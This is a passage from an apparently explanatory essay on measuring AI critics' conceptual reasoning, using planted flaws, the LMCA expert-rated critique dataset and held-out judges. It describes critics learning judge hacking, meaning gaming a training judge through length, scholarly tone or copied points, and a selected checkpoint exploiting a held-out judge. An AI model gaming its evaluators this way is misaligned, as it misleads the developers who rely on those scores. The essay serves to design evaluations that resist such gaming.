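On conceptual work, both columns require expert judgment. An expert has to decide whether the critic's objection describes the planted flaw in different words or raises a related but separate problem. An apparent false alarm might also be a real flaw that the experts had missed, so they would have to read all 30 of Critic 1's objections to intact plans. Rating a short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes, so this would take 2.5 to 7.5 hours.

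Researchers could sometimes test critics on flaws that were already in an argument instead of planting new ones. The argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, for example, has a known flaw in its second premise. A critic that attacks the first premise instead has missed the flaw, however fluently it writes. This test avoids rewarding a critic for spotting signs of editing, but it works only for arguments in which one flaw clearly matters most.

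### Scoring a critique that nobody has rated

A good critic may also raise an objection that nobody planted or foresaw. Cooper and colleagues use their LMCA dataset of expert-rated critiques to score such objections. One model writes a new critique of a position. A second model then rates that critique using the experts' rubric, the existing critiques of the same position, and the experts' ratings of those critiques.

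One text in the dataset argues for approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, partly on the grounds that voters don't have to think strategically. According to one critique, they do. Suppose Alice likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is confident that C will lose but fears that B might beat A, she should vote only for A. Four experts rated this critique's correctness at 0.96 or higher, but gave it only 0.27 to 0.35 overall, since the text has other arguments for approval voting. A model given these ratings learns that a true and well-explained objection to one part of this position should score about 0.3 overall. Without them, it might give a similar critique 0.9 for being correct.

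In this example, the experts divided the credit differently between centrality and strength. One gave the critique 0.34 for centrality and 0.94 for strength, while another gave it 0.50 and 0.55. The products, 0.32 and 0.28, are much closer than the separate ratings. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise against using either rating alone, and the same should apply to scores for new critiques.

They call the resulting ratings "fairly accurate", but they have not yet added this test to the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The LMCA part of the index still measures only how well models judge critiques, not how well they write them. The accuracy of the ratings probably varies with the examples. In the 2025 version of the dataset, 163 of the 442 positions had only one rated critique, and many others had only bad ones, which leave the rating model without an example of a good critique of that position.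 Long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong, so a rating model could learn to reward length and a scholarly tone, and a critic could learn to write that way. A critic might also copy the best point already in the dataset, unless the designers deduct credit for repetition.

### Which scores survive training

A score that measures research skill in today's models can stop doing so once developers train models to raise it. The scores differ in how informative they remain after such training.

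| Score | What it can show after training on the same game | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play win rate | Whether one player dominates the other | It stays level while both players change |
| Elo between models, or a grid of checkpoints | Who wins more before this judge, and when learning stopped | Better judge hacking looks like better research |
| Planted flaws found, minus false alarms | Whether the critic still notices known kinds of error | The critic may have learned how people plant flaws |
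| New critiques rated by a model with LMCA examples | Whether objections have improved by the experts' standards | The rating model may share the training judge's weaknesses |
| New work rated blind by experts | Whether experts prefer the later work | The sample is small, and experts can share a mistake |

The first two scores come from the training judge's verdicts, so they can't reveal that judge's errors. The other three can, provided developers keep them out of training. Suppose the training judge's average rating of the critic's objections rises from 0.50 to 0.80, while a held-out judge's average rises from 0.45 to 0.50. Most of the apparent gain is probably judge hacking. A held-out judge needs to rate only a sample of the work, so it can be slower and more expensive than the training judge. In a small test reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking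 error of 0.050 when it reasoned before rating critiques and 0.065 when it did not. The original Qwen judge's error was about 0.10 either way.

A second model judge is not enough, because in Zhou's experiment judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers after the training, although no model had trained against them. A panel of experts should therefore compare a sample of early and late work without knowing which is which. With 100 such comparisons, a 60 per cent preference for the later work is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the panel could detect a large improvement but not a small one.

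The panel should also include people who did not supply the training ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques in LMCA. A judge trained on those ratings may learn her tastes as well as her judgement, and a critic trained against that judge may learn to satisfy those tastes. If she also rated the final test, such a critic would look better than it is.

Held-out questions also stop being a fair test of a model once developers have used them to choose it. If developers score 20 checkpoints on the same questions and keep the highest, they will tend to pick one that was lucky or that happens to exploit the held-out judge. They would need fresh questions to measure the chosen version. LMCA can help supply these because, as Epoch AI notes, the dataset is not public and researchers have to request access. A model is therefore less likely to have already seen the answers, but only if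 developers who train on some of LMCA's positions set the others aside before training.
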